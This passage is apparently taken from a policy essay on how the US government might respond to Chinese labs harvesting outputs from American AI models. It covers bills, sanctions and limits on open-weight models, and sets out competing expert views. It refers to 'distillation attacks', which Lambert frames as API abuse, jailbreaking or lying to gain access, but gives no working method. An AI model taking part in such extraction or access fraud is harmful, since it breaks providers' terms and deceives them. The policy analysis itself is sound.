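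Just Security supports the bill partly because the bill's reports would have to examine the companies' methods. It acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how much any particular lab depends on distillation, and hopes an official investigation would find out. It also supports letting the president decide whether to impose sanctions, since this leaves something to bargain with.

The bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Its supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk. By mid-October, only a committee had approved the Senate version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

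The table also lists three smaller bills. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the first, Osmonbekov describes the second, and *US senators target China tech loopholes* (IANS, 2026) describes the third.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Promises information, advice and possible penalties | Issued 23 April 2026 |
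| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Names harvesters and allows sanctions | Passed a House committee 43–0 on 22 April; not law by 15 November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Has NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards | Announced 22 October |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extends export controls to use through cloud services | In committee in June |
| China AI Power Report Act | Requires yearly reports on China's AI, including illicit copying | Introduced in the Senate by 12 August |
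| Export restrictions on companies accused of harvesting | Make American chips and other goods harder to buy | None imposed over distillation by 15 October |

The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close the gap left by the Commerce Department's long-held view that using software remotely is not an export.

### Sanctions

On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese labs with sanctions, saying the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Such a mark may have come from a public dataset or an open-weight teacher, as may a model's claim to be Claude.

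The government has two main options. The first is to add a company to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American exporters would then need a licence to sell it controlled goods, and would probably be refused. IAPS favours this because harvested text is of little use without chips to train on. The second is to freeze the company's property and forbid Americans to do business with the company. IAPS suggests doing this under a 2022 law against trade-secret theft, which requires at least five of twelve listed penalties once the president has identified an offender. The government first used that law in February 2026, though not against the AI companies.

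Export restrictions would not affect published weights. A US ban on dealings with Moonshot could affect them indirectly, because its licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement with it. The biggest American hosts might then have to drop the model. People with their own hardware could continue to run it, and so could hosts in other countries.

American companies would bear part of the cost. Just Security expects cloud providers to spend a good deal on screening customers for links to the listed companies. It also says American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models would face "hard questions", and it recommends transition periods and exemptions.

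One advantage of sanctions over technical defences is that a company can't escape them by switching teacher models. Moonshot would stay on the sanctions list whether it trained on Claude, GPT or an open-weight model. For the same reason, a company would gain nothing by ending its harvesting unless the government were willing to lift the sanctions in response.

### Limiting use of the open models

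The US defence act that became law on 18 December 2025 bars the Defense Department from using DeepSeek and other Chinese and Russian AI systems, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. IAPS wants to bar every federal agency from using models made by companies in countries of concern, with exemptions for security work and research. Such rules restrict the use of weights that are already published, but only in the agencies that have to follow them.

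Some people in Washington want to go further and keep Chinese models out of American infrastructure. The White House has resisted this so far. In July it defended open-weight models while accusing Moonshot, and Axios thought that distinction could become the basis for action against particular companies. In September Congress took up a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

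Lambert doesn't expect an outright ban, but worries that vague legal risks and paperwork could have the same effect. Western academics and small companies would then lose nearly all the Chinese open-weight models they work with. Lambert estimates that building a replacement and winning users for it would take at least six months, by which time many researchers would have moved to closed services or other subjects.

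A ban on models built from harvested text would also be hard to confine to Chinese models. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are, in Lambert's words, "in large part distilled" from Chinese open-weight models, and Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on text from Kimi. A ban that covered Nemotron and Inkling would hurt American open models too, but if it exempted them, whatever Kimi may have learned from Claude could still reach the public through an American model.

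### What should the rules try to stop?

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any customer who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. He also argues that allowing only models that nobody could distil would protect two or three big companies and harm everyone else. He would leave distillation alone and sanction Chinese labs that commit fraud on an industrial scale, which he thinks the government already has the powers to do. He expects this to slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

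Lambert agrees about which conduct to target but objects to calling it a "distillation attack", because the term makes a standard research method sound criminal when the actual offence is breaking into an API or lying to get access. He would call it "jailbreaking or abuse". He says most people already treat "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing, and fears they will do the same with "distillation" and "distillation attack". The term could soon have legal force, since the AI Cyber Defense Act would require NIST to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between open models.

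IAPS is more willing to act despite doubts about how much copying helps. It acknowledges those doubts but argues that the potential harm justifies precaution. Its best argument is that a company knowingly breaking a provider's terms has little reason to stop if it risks losing only some accounts. But precaution also burdens Americans, and how much of that burden they should accept depends on how many months copying saves.

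Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of the leading Chinese labs, questions whether stopping the harvesting would serve American interests. In the newsletter Interconnected, Xu describes harvesting as a shortcut for labs that lack good data. China has no equivalent of the American companies that pay programmers and consultants to produce training examples. Building such an industry isn't hard, so cutting off Claude would set Chinese labs back temporarily and push them to fix their data problem. Xu suggests that if the aim is to keep them behind, letting some copying continue "may not be a bad idea".

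Two of Xu's claims look weaker now. Xu thought that labs inside large technology companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Xiaomi's, had enough of their own data and much less need to harvest outputs from closed models. Anthropic has since accused both of doing so, and its figure for Alibaba is by far the largest it has published. Xu also says a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, but Nvidia's largest Llama model scored higher than its teacher, R1, on a science test after further reinforcement learning.

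Xu expects copying to keep Chinese labs from learning how to lead, but Pat Harrigan, a Republican sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, expects it to help them overtake the United States. Harrigan told Johnson that China is content to stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10% of the cost, and could use the money it saves to "leapfrog" the United States later.

The two predictions differ on whether a lab that copies also develops its own skills. The evidence on the Chinese labs suggests that it does. Lambert and Fedasiuk both credit them with serious research of their own, and most of the work on a new model comes after the first fine-tuning. That counts against Xu's hope that tolerance will keep them dependent. It also means that cutting them off would mainly delay them, as Xu and Fedasiuk both expect. George Whitesides, the bill's Democratic sponsor, sees another benefit in the delay,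 saying that each month gives time to build safeguards. The delay would be shorter wherever an open-weight model could serve equally well as the teacher.
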